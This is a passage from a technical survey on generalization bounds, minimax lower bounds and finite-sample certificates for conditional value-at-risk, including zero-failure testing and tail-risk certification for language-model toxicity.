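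The first term has a factor of 1/α, as do the earlier bounds. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that 1/√α is enough, as it is for bounded losses. The conjecture is false as worded, but only by a logarithmic factor.

To see that a version with a logarithm is true, recall that their proof writes CVaR as the mean of a reweighted loss. Let Y = q(L − μ), where q denotes the worst-case weights, and suppose that VaR is at least μ. Then Y is never negative, and the sample average of a nonnegative variable falls t below its mean with probability at most exp(−nt²/(2E[Y²])). Since no weight exceeds 1/α, E[Y²] is at most S/α, where S is the CVaR of the squared excess of the loss over its mean. For a sub-Gaussian loss, S is at most 2σ²(1 + ln(1/α)). The first term of the bound can therefore be

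2σ √( (1 + ln(1/α)) ln(1/δ) / (nα) ),

which is 0.29σ in the example instead of 0.94σ.

The logarithm of α can't be removed from the bound. Let the loss be σ√(2 ln(2/α)) with probability α/2 and 0 otherwise. This loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ for small α, and the standard deviation of its empirical CVaR is about σ√(ln(2/α)/(nα)). In the example, the conjectured margin is 0.095σ. Empirical CVaR is too low by more than that in about 9% of samples, but the conjecture allows only 5%. The discrepancy grows as α shrinks, so a larger constant wouldn't fix the conjecture.

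If the tails are heavier and only the second moment of the loss is finite, then by the same argument S can be as large as E[(L − μ)²]/α, which restores the full factor of 1/α.

### The rate for heavy tails

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that losses are nonnegative and that E[L^(1+λ)] is at most M for every model, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this means a finite variance. For smaller λ the variance can be infinite. If the class has pseudo-dimension d, the CVaR of the model with the lowest empirical CVaR exceeds the best in the class by at most order

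(M^(1/(1+λ)) / α) × ( (d ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n )^(λ/(1+λ)).

They also prove a lower bound of the same order, up to a factor of ln n, so no other training method can do much better under this assumption. The table omits constants and the complexity of the class, and uses M = 1, n = 100,000 and α = 0.01.

| λ | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve it | Size of error | Largest possible CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
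| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 2.2 | 22 |
| 0.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times | 10 | 40 |

The reason for the slow rates is that a huge loss can be too rare to appear in the sample. Compare a model that never has a loss with one that has a loss of (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)) with probability 1/n, which is as large as the moment condition allows. The second model's CVaR is

(Mn)^(1/(1+λ)) / (nα) = M^(1/(1+λ)) / (α n^(λ/(1+λ))).

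About 37% of samples contain no such loss, and the two models look identical on those samples. Telling them apart requires a further assumption, such as the tail shapes used in extreme value theory. The proof by Mulumudi and colleagues spreads the huge loss over many rare cases and has each model fail on a different half of them, which makes the result depend on the complexity of the model class.

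When losses are bounded by B, rare events that the sample may miss have less effect on CVaR. A loss of B with probability 1/n contributes only B/(nα) to CVaR, which is less than the usual margin of order B/√(nα). The hardest bounded cases involve failures with probability close to α, which lead to the factor 1/√α.

The moment condition allows CVaR itself to grow as α shrinks, up to (M/α)^(1/(1+λ)), which offsets part of the factor 1/α when the error is measured relative to this maximum. The relative error is of order (nα)^(−λ/(1+λ)), so the tail sample size nα still determines the relative precision, as it does for bounded losses.

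For dependent data, such as time series whose dependence fades exponentially, Mulumudi and colleagues state the same rate with n/ln n in place of n. The printed proof doesn't establish this when λ is below 1, because at the cap they choose, one of its two error terms grows with n.

### Confidence and capped losses

The theorem's dependence on δ is too optimistic. Mulumudi and colleagues state that, for a single fixed model, empirical CVaR overestimates the true value by no more than

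(2M^(1/(1+λ)) / α) × ( ln(2/δ) / n )^(λ/(1+λ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Take λ = 1, M = 1 and δ = 0.0001, so that this limit is 6.3/(α√n). Now let the loss be √(n/(2δ)) with probability 2δ/n and 0 otherwise. A sample contains such a loss with probability of about 2δ, and empirical CVaR is then too high by about 71/(α√n). The proof derives a weaker inequality, in which the margin grows like a power of 1/δ, and then replaces it with a stronger one that it attributes to known results.

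Overestimating the best model's CVaR can cause training to reject that model, so the bound on the trained model's CVaR has the same fault when δ is very small. At a fixed confidence level such as 95%, this does not affect the rate in n.

Capping each loss at (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)) before computing CVaR solves the problem. The cap lowers the true CVaR by at most order M^(1/(1+λ))/(α n^(λ/(1+λ))), no more than the error that sampling causes anyway. In return, no single observation can have an unlimited effect. For the model that minimizes the capped CVaR, Mulumudi and colleagues obtain a margin of this order multiplied by

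1/λ + √(8 ln(1/δ)) + (2/3) ln(1/δ),

plus a term for the complexity of the class. At λ = 1 and δ = 0.0001 the multiplier is about 16. Capping also shows why underestimation was never the difficulty. Uncapped empirical CVaR is at least as large as the capped version, so it can't be too low by more.

To set the cap, the developer has to know λ and M, which the data can't reveal for the same reason that they can't reveal the huge loss.

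### The error from estimating the threshold

Empirical CVaR estimates both the VaR threshold and the average excess over it from the same data. Mulumudi and colleagues separate the error caused by estimating the threshold from the error in the average excess over the true VaR. They assume that moving the threshold a small distance u from VaR changes the exceedance probability by an amount on the order of u^κ, with κ at least 1. A positive, finite density near VaR gives κ = 1, and a larger κ means fewer losses lie close to VaR.

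Suppose the sample estimates every exceedance probability to within ε. The estimated threshold is then within order ε^(1/κ) of VaR. But the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is flat at its minimum, so moving the threshold by u changes its value by only order u^(κ+1)/α. The extra error is therefore of order

ε^(1+1/κ) / α.

For classes of finite VC dimension, ε is of order √(ln n/n), so this is about 1/(nα) when κ = 1, up to logarithms, and always smaller than ε/α. The rates in Mulumudi and colleagues suggest that the extra error is not essential under heavy tails, although they describe it as essential, because the error from sampling the tail shrinks no faster than n^(−1/2) in the worst case and so dominates. The threshold error depends only on exceedance probabilities near VaR, not on the size of the losses beyond it.

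The estimated threshold can be unstable even when the CVaR estimate is stable. In the running example, 10% of cases have a positive loss, and the smallest positive loss is 0.1. At α = 0.10, every threshold from 0 to 0.1 gives the correct CVaR of 0.19. The estimated threshold can therefore jump between 0 and 0.1 from one sample to the next, however large the samples are, without making the CVaR estimate less accurate.

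### When one observation decides the choice of model

A single extreme loss can change which model has the lowest empirical CVaR. Mulumudi and colleagues prove this with two models, A and B. Most cases have a loss of 0 under both. On the rest, A has a heavy-tailed loss Z, and B's loss is Z plus a small constant γ, except when Z lies between n and 2n, where B's loss is lower than A's by a fixed fraction of n. These exceptions are so rare that A has the lower true CVaR. But if exactly one appears in the sample and no loss is larger, B has the lower empirical CVaR. Replacing that observation with one whose loss is 0 gives A the lower empirical CVaR again.

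The probability of drawing such a sample is at least of order

n^(−λ) / (ln n)².

For λ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.0001 times an unspecified constant. If the gap between the models' true CVaRs stays fixed, the probability is at most of order n^(−λ), since changing the winner takes a loss of order n. The instability therefore becomes rarer with more data, though slowly when λ is small. The example uses a different pair of models for each n, so it doesn't describe one training problem with a growing dataset.

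Mulumudi and colleagues' example doesn't support their view that training on the average loss is more stable than training on CVaR. Fewer than a fraction α of cases have a positive loss, so each model's CVaR is its average loss divided by α. Minimizing the average loss would therefore pick the same model, and the same observation would change the choice.

### Contaminated data

Some extreme observations are errors or were planted to mislead the developer. Mulumudi and colleagues propose a truncated median-of-means estimator for data in which a fraction r is corrupted. It divides the sample at random into blocks. For each model and threshold, it caps the values of the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, averages them within each block and takes the median of the block averages. Training then minimizes this median over models and thresholds. Corrupted blocks can't move the median far as long as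 most blocks are sound.

The error is at most the usual heavy-tailed error plus a contamination term of order

M^(1/(1+λ)) r^(λ/(1+λ)) / α,

which doesn't shrink with more data. No method can avoid it, because corrupting a fraction r of the data can hide a large loss that has probability r. As a share of the largest possible CVaR, it is (r/α)^(λ/(1+λ)). The corrupted fraction therefore has to be small compared with α, not just compared with 1. At λ = 1 and α = 0.01, corrupting 1% of the data can make the estimate worthless, and corrupting 0.01% still leaves an error of up to about 10% of the maximum.

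The rate here seems to come mostly from the cap. Corrupting a fraction r of values between 0 and a cap moves their plain average by at most r times the cap, which gives the same rate without the median. The median also makes training difficult. Mulumudi and colleagues search a grid of models and thresholds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which they say is feasible only in low dimensions.

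### A robust estimator for finite variance

*Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (Holland and Haress, 2020) gives an earlier estimator for nonnegative, continuous losses that needs only a finite variance and some regularity near VaR. It splits 2n observations in half and estimates VaR from the second half. In the first half, it sets every loss below that estimate to zero, computes a robust mean of the resulting n values, and divides by α. The robust mean can be the median of about ln(1/δ) block averages.

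They require the distribution function to be neither too flat nor too steep near VaR. Let ρ be the ratio of its steepest to its shallowest slope there. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, and enough data, the error is at most

(1/α) ( cσ_α + ρV/√2 ) √( (1 + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

Here V is VaR at tail fraction α/2, c is about 3.3 for the median of block averages, and σ_α² is at most the part of E[L²] that comes from the worst 2α fraction of cases.

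This bound depends on n and α in the same way as the bound of Mulumudi and colleagues at λ = 1, but improves on it in two ways. The confidence term is logarithmic without a cap that depends on a known M, and σ_α measures only the tail instead of the whole distribution. For bounded losses, σ_α is at most B√(2α), so the first part of the margin has the better rate of 1/√(nα).

The second part does not, and it is often larger. For an exponential loss with mean 1, CVaR at α = 0.01 is 5.6. With 100,000 observations and 95% confidence, the margin is at least 6.4, even if ρ is 1, and about 61% of it comes from V. This part arises because the method averages whole losses above the threshold instead of their excess over it, so including or leaving out a case near VaR changes the total by about VaR. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the same case changes the total by almost nothing. Holland and Haress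 remark that their learning algorithm could use this formula instead and drop the condition on slopes.

That algorithm avoids minimizing a robust estimate directly because, as *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* explains, such estimates are easy to compute for a given model but hard to minimize, since they may not be convex even when the loss is. The algorithm instead runs stochastic gradient descent on the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression several times, each time on a separate part of the data, and uses the robust estimator on fresh data to choose among the resulting models. As in Holland and Haress's method for spectral risks, the repeated runs make the guarantee hold with high probability and not only on average.

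The guarantee allows unbounded losses but, like Soma and Yoshida's, requires the loss to be convex with a slope of at most G and the parameters to lie in a region of diameter D. Two models' losses on the same case can therefore differ by at most GD, so a case with a very large loss is almost equally bad for every model. Absolute error with bounded inputs and heavy-tailed labels meets the slope condition, but squared error with the same labels does not, because there is no limit on how much the parameters can change an extreme loss.

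## What is the smallest sample that could ever suffice?

An upper bound shows that some method works with a given amount of data. A minimax lower bound shows that every method has at least a stated error on some distribution in a given class. The lower bound for heavy-tailed losses in the previous section was of this kind. For losses between 0 and B, the unavoidable error is of order B/√(nα), the same order as the margin of empirical CVaR.

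A minimax bound applies to the hardest distributions, and many problems are easier. *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, for example, compares a steady model with an erratic one, and a smaller α makes it easier to choose the right one. But developers rarely know enough about the loss distribution to rule out the hard cases.

### Two failure rates that look alike

Mansouri proves the bound with Le Cam's two-point method, which uses two distributions that have different CVaRs but produce similar samples. An estimator that was accurate for both could be used to tell which distribution a sample came from, so if no test can do that reliably, no such estimator exists.

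The total variation distance T between two distributions of samples is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Le Cam's inequality, which *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives, implies that any test that tries to tell the two distributions apart has an error probability of at least (1 − T)/2 under one of them.

Let the loss be B with probability p and 0 otherwise, so that CVaR is pB/α as long as p is at most α. Mansouri compares the failure rates

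p₀ = α/2 and p₁ = α/2 + c√(α/n),

where c is a small constant. The two CVaRs differ by cB/√(nα). The expected numbers of failures differ by c√(nα), but chance alone moves the number of failures by about √(nα/2), which hides the difference when c is small.

With n = 100,000, α = 0.01, B = 1 and c = 0.5, the sample contains 500 failures on average under one failure rate and 516 under the other. The CVaRs are 0.500 and 0.516, while the average losses differ by only 0.00016. The total variation distance between the two sample distributions is about 0.27, so under one of the two rates, any estimator misses the true CVaR by at least 0.008 with probability at least 36%.

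The same reasoning limits how small the margins can be at 95% confidence, and the limit is tightest when the failure rate is close to α. In this example, no test can distinguish a CVaR of 0.9 from a CVaR of 1 with much less than a 5% chance of error in each direction, so the margins for underestimation and overestimation must add up to at least about 0.10. Kagrecha and colleagues' margins add up to 0.20, so a better method could at most halve their sum. Any method needs at least about 18 million cases to achieve margins of 0.0039 in both directions, as for the average loss.

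If nα is about 1 or less, Mansouri compares failure rates of α/2 and α, which give CVaRs of B/2 and B. At α = 0.01, a sample of 100 cases contains on average half a failure under the first rate and one failure under the second. Any estimator is then wrong by at least B/4 with a probability of at least 38% under one of the two rates.

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) had already applied the two-point method to training. Its model has one parameter, which acts like the size of a bet. Most cases bring a gain proportional to the bet, and a share close to α bring a small loss. If that share is slightly above α, the worst fraction α of cases consists entirely of losses, so the best bet is zero. If it is slightly below α, the worst fraction includes enough gains to make the largest bet the best one. A sample of n cases can't reliably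 distinguish these two situations, so the expected distance from the best CVaR is at least of order GD/√(nα) for any method, where G limits the slope of the loss and D is the diameter of the parameter region.

Soma and Yoshida's guarantee for gradient descent, of order 1/(α√n), is therefore larger than the lower bound by a factor of 1/√α. Levy and colleagues close this gap, up to logarithmic factors, with a different algorithm for convex losses. It estimates each gradient from a batch of random size, usually small and occasionally large, and weights the estimates so that on average they equal the gradient of a large batch. For bandit problems, in which a system learns by trying options, *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* proves a lower bound that also contains a factor of 1/√α.

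### An ordinary learning problem hidden in the tail

In a second argument, Mansouri explains why nα replaces n. The argument starts with an ordinary learning problem, where losses lie between 0 and B and the goal is a low average loss. Mansouri then constructs a new population in which a fraction α of cases come from this problem and the rest are blanks, on which every model has zero loss. For any model, the CVaR in the new population equals the average loss in the original problem.

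To check this, let a be the model's loss on a random case from the original problem. At a threshold η of zero or more, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives

η + α E[(a − η)₊] / α = E[max(a, η)].

This is smallest at η = 0, where it equals E[a]. Negative thresholds only make the expression larger.

A sample of n cases from the new population contains about nα informative ones. Mansouri turns this into a proof by showing that any CVaR method could also solve the original problem. Given 4nα ordinary cases, a developer can build an artificial sample of size n, in which each entry is an ordinary case with probability α and a blank otherwise. The developer then runs the CVaR method on this sample. The ordinary cases almost never run out unless nα is small, because the artificial sample uses only nα of them on average. So a CVaR method with n cases can't do much better on this population than the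 best ordinary method with 4nα cases. At α = 0.01, a CVaR method with a million cases can't do much better than the best ordinary method with 40,000.

Choosing among M models from m ordinary cases has a known minimax error of order B√(ln(M)/m) for the hardest list of models. With m = 4nα, the embedding gives a lower bound for CVaR of order

B √( ln(M) / (nα) ),

or B if that is smaller. This matches Mansouri's upper bound for a finite list up to a constant, so no training method can improve on minimizing empirical CVaR by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

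Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, proves a similar result for yes-or-no classifiers of VC dimension d. The proof divides the tail into d equally likely groups of cases. In each group, one label is slightly more common than the other, and the learner has to work out which. If only a fraction π of cases have a recorded outcome, the expected distance from the best CVaR is at least

(1/16) √( d / (nπα) )

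for some distribution, provided d is at most nπα. With a million labelled cases, α = 0.01 and d = 10, this is 0.002. The earlier upper bound for a class of this size had a margin of 0.29 at 95% confidence. The two agree in how they depend on d and nα, apart from a logarithm, but their constants are far apart.

This bound assumes that recorded and missing outcomes follow the same pattern. Without that assumption, even unlimited data may not be enough. In an example from the same paper, a quarter of outcomes are recorded, half of them 0 and half 1, and α = 0.5. A classifier that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1 have the same error rate on the recorded cases. If every missing outcome is 0, their CVaRs are 0.25 and 1, respectively. If every missing outcome is 1, the values are reversed.

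### When no failure appears

When α is very small, a sample may contain no failures. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn) for small p.

Suppose a developer wants to certify that CVaR is at most εB, for some ε below 1. If each failure costs B, this means showing that p is at most εα. Consider a method that issues the certificate whenever the sample contains no failures. A model whose failure rate is just above εα doesn't deserve the certificate, but it gets one with a probability of about (1 − εα)ⁿ. Keeping this probability below δ takes about

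n = ln(1/δ) / (εα)

failure-free cases. That many are also enough for any loss between 0 and B. If all n losses are zero, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability of a positive loss is at most ln(1/δ)/n, and CVaR is at most B/α times that.

The table gives the number of failure-free cases for 95% confidence.

| α | CVaR at most 0.5B | CVaR at most 0.1B | CVaR at most 0.01B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
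| 0.001 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.000001 | 6 million | 30 million | 300 million |

The tail sample size nα is 6, 30 and 300 in every row. When nα is below about 3, a model with a failure rate of α, which gives the largest possible CVaR, has more than a 5% chance of producing a sample with no failures. Such a sample therefore cannot rule out the largest possible CVaR at 95% confidence.

A certificate takes the fewest cases when the sample contains no failures. At α = 0.001, a certificate for 0.1B then needs about 30,000 cases, but one failure raises that to about 47,000. Even a good model may need more than the minimum, since one with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without failing. Estimating CVaR to within 0.1B in either direction takes at least roughly 240,000 cases in the worst case, eight times the minimum for a certificate.

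This calculation is well established in mechanical and electrical engineering, according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024). *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion by sampling takes about three billion runs of a program. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) estimates that human drivers cause at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. Showing that a self-driving car is no worse would take about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident.

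A better estimator can't reduce the required sample size, because a model that never fails and one that fails with probability εα produce the same data whenever the sample is clean. Any method that certifies the safe model on those data also certifies the unsafe one. Choosing tests adaptively doesn't help either. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of clean results that also covers evaluators who use earlier results to choose each test and decide when to stop.

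*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) expresses the limit in terms of odds. Suppose an evaluator can run at most 100,000 prompts and wants to know whether a model's rate of harmful answers is p or half of p. If p is below about 0.000014, even a run with no harmful answers changes the odds between the two rates by less than a factor of two.

### Assumptions that reduce the sample

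Using fewer cases requires information from outside the sample, such as a proof that most inputs cannot cause failures. Suppose program analysis shows that failures can occur only in a region containing a fraction w of all inputs. The overall failure rate is then w times the rate inside the region, so the developer needs only w ln(1/δ)/(εα) clean cases, all drawn from that region. With w = 0.01, the 30 million cases in the table fall to 300,000. The developer must know w, or an upper limit on it, and be able to sample from the region.

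A failure may also require several steps, each of which the developer can test separately. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study AI agents that could do serious harm only by passing k milestones in order. The tests start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone. For a single uninterrupted attempt, the number of clean tests needed falls from order 1/p to order (1/p)^(1/k), where p is the permitted probability of completing the task. With p = 0.0000001, the value used to get the 30 million in the table, two milestones require about 9,500 tests in total and four require 168.

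This large saving depends on the agent never being more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The tests can't check this assumption. Repeated attempts also increase the number of tests, especially if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

Better tests can help too, if the evaluator knows how well they separate safe models from unsafe ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a red-team campaign (a deliberate attempt to provoke harmful behaviour) succeeds against an unsafe model with probability 0.9 and against a safe one with probability 0.1. One unsuccessful campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, if the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%. The evaluator has to establish the campaign's two success probabilities separately.

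Importance sampling draws more inputs from areas where failures are likely, then reweights the results to correct for the oversampling. The developer needs to know the relative probabilities of inputs and have some idea of where failures occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tests such methods alongside others that extrapolate from a model's internal activations. Developers can also assume that the sizes of moderate losses predict how often extreme ones occur, an approach a later section examines.

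When outcomes are missing, an assumption about how they differ from recorded ones can narrow the range of possible CVaR values. Mansouri limits the ratio of the odds of a 1 among missing outcomes to the odds among recorded ones. In the example with a quarter of outcomes recorded, a limit of two in either direction narrows the range for both classifiers from between 0.25 and 1 to between 0.75 and 1. This still doesn't show which classifier is better.

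### The cost of privacy

Protecting privacy requires a larger sample. Under differential privacy, changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is now the privacy parameter and smaller values mean stronger protection. One record can move empirical CVaR by up to B/(nα), so the standard method masks its effect with random noise of average size B/(εnα). Mansouri proves that, for ε up to 1, no private method can avoid an error of this order, even if it knows VaR in advance. When choosing from M models, the smallest achievable gap from the lowest CVaR is of order B√(ln(2M)/(nα)) + B ln(2M)/(εnα), or B if that is smaller. With n = 100,000, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the noise in a single CVaR estimate averages 0.01 at α = 0.01, less than the typical sampling error of up to about 0.03. At α = 0.0001 the noise averages 1, equal to the largest possible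 loss.

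## How is the tail risk of a finished model certified?

The complexity term in the bounds for trained models disappears if the developer sets some cases aside and doesn't use them until the model is final. The fixed model's losses on these n fresh cases are then independent draws from a single distribution. A certificate is an upper limit on a risk measure of that distribution, such as conditional value-at-risk, computed from the draws and valid with probability at least 1 − δ. The calculation is the same whether the model has ten weights or a billion.

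The test cases remain fresh only if their results don't influence the model. A developer who tests m finished candidates on the same cases and might deploy any of them can allow each certificate a failure probability of δ/m, as in the union bound.

### Failure rates and quantiles

The simplest certificate is for an exceedance probability. Suppose the developer fixes a loss threshold in advance, and k of the n fresh losses exceed it. The exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the exceedance probability p that solves

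P( at most k exceedances in n cases, each with probability p ) = δ.

If the true exceedance probability were above this limit, k or fewer exceedances would occur with probability below δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.0030 for no exceedances, 0.0047 for one, 0.0105 for five and 0.017 for ten. Hoeffding's inequality would add 0.039 to the observed share in every case.

For VaR, the largest of the n losses is a valid limit if n is large enough. It is too low only if all n losses are below VaR. Each loss is below VaR with probability at most 1 − α, so this happens with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ, which is no more than δ once

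n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the developer needs 299 cases. With more cases, the developer can use a loss smaller than the largest one as the limit. The k-th largest loss is a valid limit if a binomial count with n trials and success probability α is below k with probability at most δ. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.01, the developer can use the fifth-largest loss.

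Both certificates hold for every loss distribution, including those with ties or heavy tails.

### Why CVaR requires a largest possible loss

No method can certify CVaR for every loss distribution, because a huge loss can be too rare to appear in the sample. Changing an arbitrarily small share s of the losses in any nonnegative distribution to a huge value H leaves almost every sample unchanged, but makes CVaR at least sH/α, which exceeds any finite upper bound if H is large enough. A method that is wrong at most 5% of the time must therefore return an infinite upper bound for at least 95% of samples from the original distribution.

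A developer can certify a finite upper bound on a model's CVaR if they know the largest possible loss, B. Many scores have a maximum by design, such as a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The usual approach is to find a lower bound G on the distribution function F(t) = P(L ≤ t), where L is the loss. Each quantile of F is then at most the same quantile of G, so the CVaR of F is at most the CVaR of G. A sample can support such a bound at each observed loss, but the bound stays below 1 even at the largest observed loss. In the worst case, all the remaining probability is at B, so if B is infinite, the CVaR of G is too.

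Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, construct G from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true distribution function is nowhere more than

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

below the empirical one. The worst distribution that meets this condition takes a share ε of the probability from the smallest losses and moves it to B. Its CVaR is the certificate:

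CVaR ≤ (ε/α) × B + (1 − ε/α) × (empirical CVaR at tail fraction α − ε),

or B if ε is at least α. Thomas and Learned-Miller write this as a sum over the sorted losses. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), which concerns planning with incomplete information, derives an equivalent and simpler form in terms of CVaR.

The bound exceeds empirical CVaR by at most εB/α, the margin from the one-data-point argument, and by less when the observed tail losses are close to B. Mhammedi and colleagues describe the bound as very sharp in practice despite its suboptimal dependence on α. At small α, it improves on Brown's inequality for underestimation for some tails but not others. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.01, it is tighter only if the losses that drop out of the tail average more than about 0.63B.

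### Fixing the threshold first

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives another way to certify CVaR, which is at most η + E[(L − η)₊]/α for any threshold η. If the developer chooses η from other data, such as the training set, they only have to certify the mean of the excess (L − η)₊, which lies between 0 and B − η. A poor choice of η makes the certificate looser but not invalid, and a small error in η loosens it only slightly.

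Gaffke's method gives a tight upper limit for such means. It lists the n observed values together with the largest possible one, draws n + 1 random weights that add up to 1, with every such set equally likely, and computes the weighted average. The limit is the (1 − δ)-quantile of that average over many draws of the weights. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) conjectured that limits of this type are always valid, and Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved Gaffke's conjecture in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) notes that the method gives the exact binomial limit for yes-or-no data. According to *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026), no interval with guaranteed coverage can be narrower to first order in large samples.

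The table applies these methods to the running example, at α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The sample has 1,000 cases: 900 have a loss of 0, 90 have a loss of 0.1, and 10 have a loss of 1.

| Risk | Method | Upper limit | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a loss above 0.5 | Exact binomial | 0.017 | 0.01 |
| VaR | 39th-largest loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR | Thomas and Learned-Miller | 0.98 | 0.28 |
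| CVaR | Kagrecha and colleagues' inequality | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| CVaR | η = 0.1, then Gaffke's limit | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Thomas and Learned-Miller's limit is so high because it moves a probability of ε = 0.039 to a loss of 1, and that probability fills more than three quarters of the tail.

### Quantile risk control

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) also starts from a lower bound on the distribution function, but allows the bound to be tighter in the tail. The method has four steps.

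1. Sort the losses and choose a statistic that measures how far the values of F at the sorted losses fall below what chance would produce. For a continuous loss, the value of F at the i-th smallest loss has the same distribution as the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Ties can only make it larger.
2. Compute the critical value, which the statistic stays above with probability at least 1 − δ. This calculation doesn't involve the loss distribution.
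3. Convert the critical value into numbers b₁, …, bₙ such that F is at least bᵢ at the i-th smallest loss, for every i at once. Between observed losses, keep the last value, and let the function jump to 1 only at B.
4. Compute the CVaR of the resulting staircase. It is the CVaR of a distribution that puts probability bᵢ − bᵢ₋₁ on the i-th smallest loss (with b₀ = 0) and 1 − bₙ on B.

The choice of statistic determines where the staircase is tight. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic makes the same allowance at every rank, much like Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound. But sorted uniform random numbers vary less near the ends: with n = 1,000, the middle one has a standard deviation of 0.016 and the largest has one of 0.001. The Berk–Jones statistic compares each rank with its own distribution, so it can make a much smaller allowance in the tail. At the largest of 1,000 losses, its 95% limit leaves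 a probability between 0.003 and 0.01 for B, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit leaves about 0.039. Snell and colleagues add a truncated version, which ignores ranks too low to affect the tail and tightens the limits at the remaining ranks.

1 − bₙ is at least about ln(1/δ)/n, whatever statistic is used. The CVaR certificate is therefore at least about B ln(1/δ)/(nα) even if every observed loss is zero, which matches the formula for failure-free samples.

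Snell and colleagues tested the method on a network that labelled objects from 80 classes in photographs from the MS-COCO dataset. They used it to choose how confident the network had to be before including a label, with a loss that combined missed and false labels. Over 1,000 random trials at δ = 0.05, the truncated Berk–Jones version certified a CVaR of 0.419 on average, compared with a CVaR of 0.207 on test data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov version certified 0.971, close to the maximum of 1.

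The same staircase gives limits for the mean, VaR, CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles, and these limits all hold at the same time. A developer can therefore report a different risk later without testing again, but a method designed for a single risk often gives a tighter limit. For the mean, the best specialized method certified a limit of 0.055 and Berk–Jones certified 0.088, while the mean on test data was 0.048.

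### Certificates for language models

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses these limits to choose a system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a chatbot. The method computes a certificate for each candidate prompt and keeps the prompts whose certified risk is below a chosen threshold. The certificates hold for all the kept prompts at once, so the developer can then pick the most helpful one using the same data.

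One experiment tested 20 prompts on 3,500 user queries from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset. Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, wrote the responses, and an automatic scorer called Detoxify rated their toxicity from 0 to 1. The requirement was a value-at-risk (VaR) of at most 0.05 at α = 0.075, with 95% confidence. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness violated this requirement on test data. With that prompt, the model's response at the relevant quantile suggested putting a bomb in a roller coaster. The prompt chosen with the certificate met the requirement, and with it the model refused to answer the same query.

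Covering 20 prompts loosens the certificates only slightly here. If each certificate used a single ranked score at δ = 0.05/20, it would be roughly the 220th-largest score, whereas the plain estimate of VaR is the 263rd-largest. Zollo and colleagues used the Berk–Jones limit, which is somewhat looser because it covers other quantiles too. A certificate for VaR does not limit toxicity in the remaining 7.5% of responses. Zollo and colleagues also adapted the method to one kind of difference between test and deployment data.

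Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) certify CVaR itself in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. Their system generates several responses to a prompt and keeps those that an automatic scorer rates below a cutoff. The loss is the worst toxicity rating that humans give to any of the kept responses, or zero if none are kept. The method looks for the highest cutoff such that the certified CVaR stays within a target at that cutoff and every lower one.

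Raising the cutoff can only add responses, so the loss never decreases. The chosen cutoff can therefore be too high only if the certificate is too low at the cutoff where the true CVaR crosses the target. That cutoff doesn't depend on the sample, so a union bound over cutoffs is unnecessary.

The certificate is empirical CVaR plus

z × (standard deviation of max(L, VaR)) / (α√n),

where both VaR and the standard deviation come from the sample, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. This margin has the better dependence on α, but it relies on the normal approximation. Although Chen and colleagues' introduction promises finite-sample guarantees, their theorem holds only as n goes to infinity. If a model's only losses come from failures too rare to appear in the sample, the formula certifies a CVaR of exactly zero.

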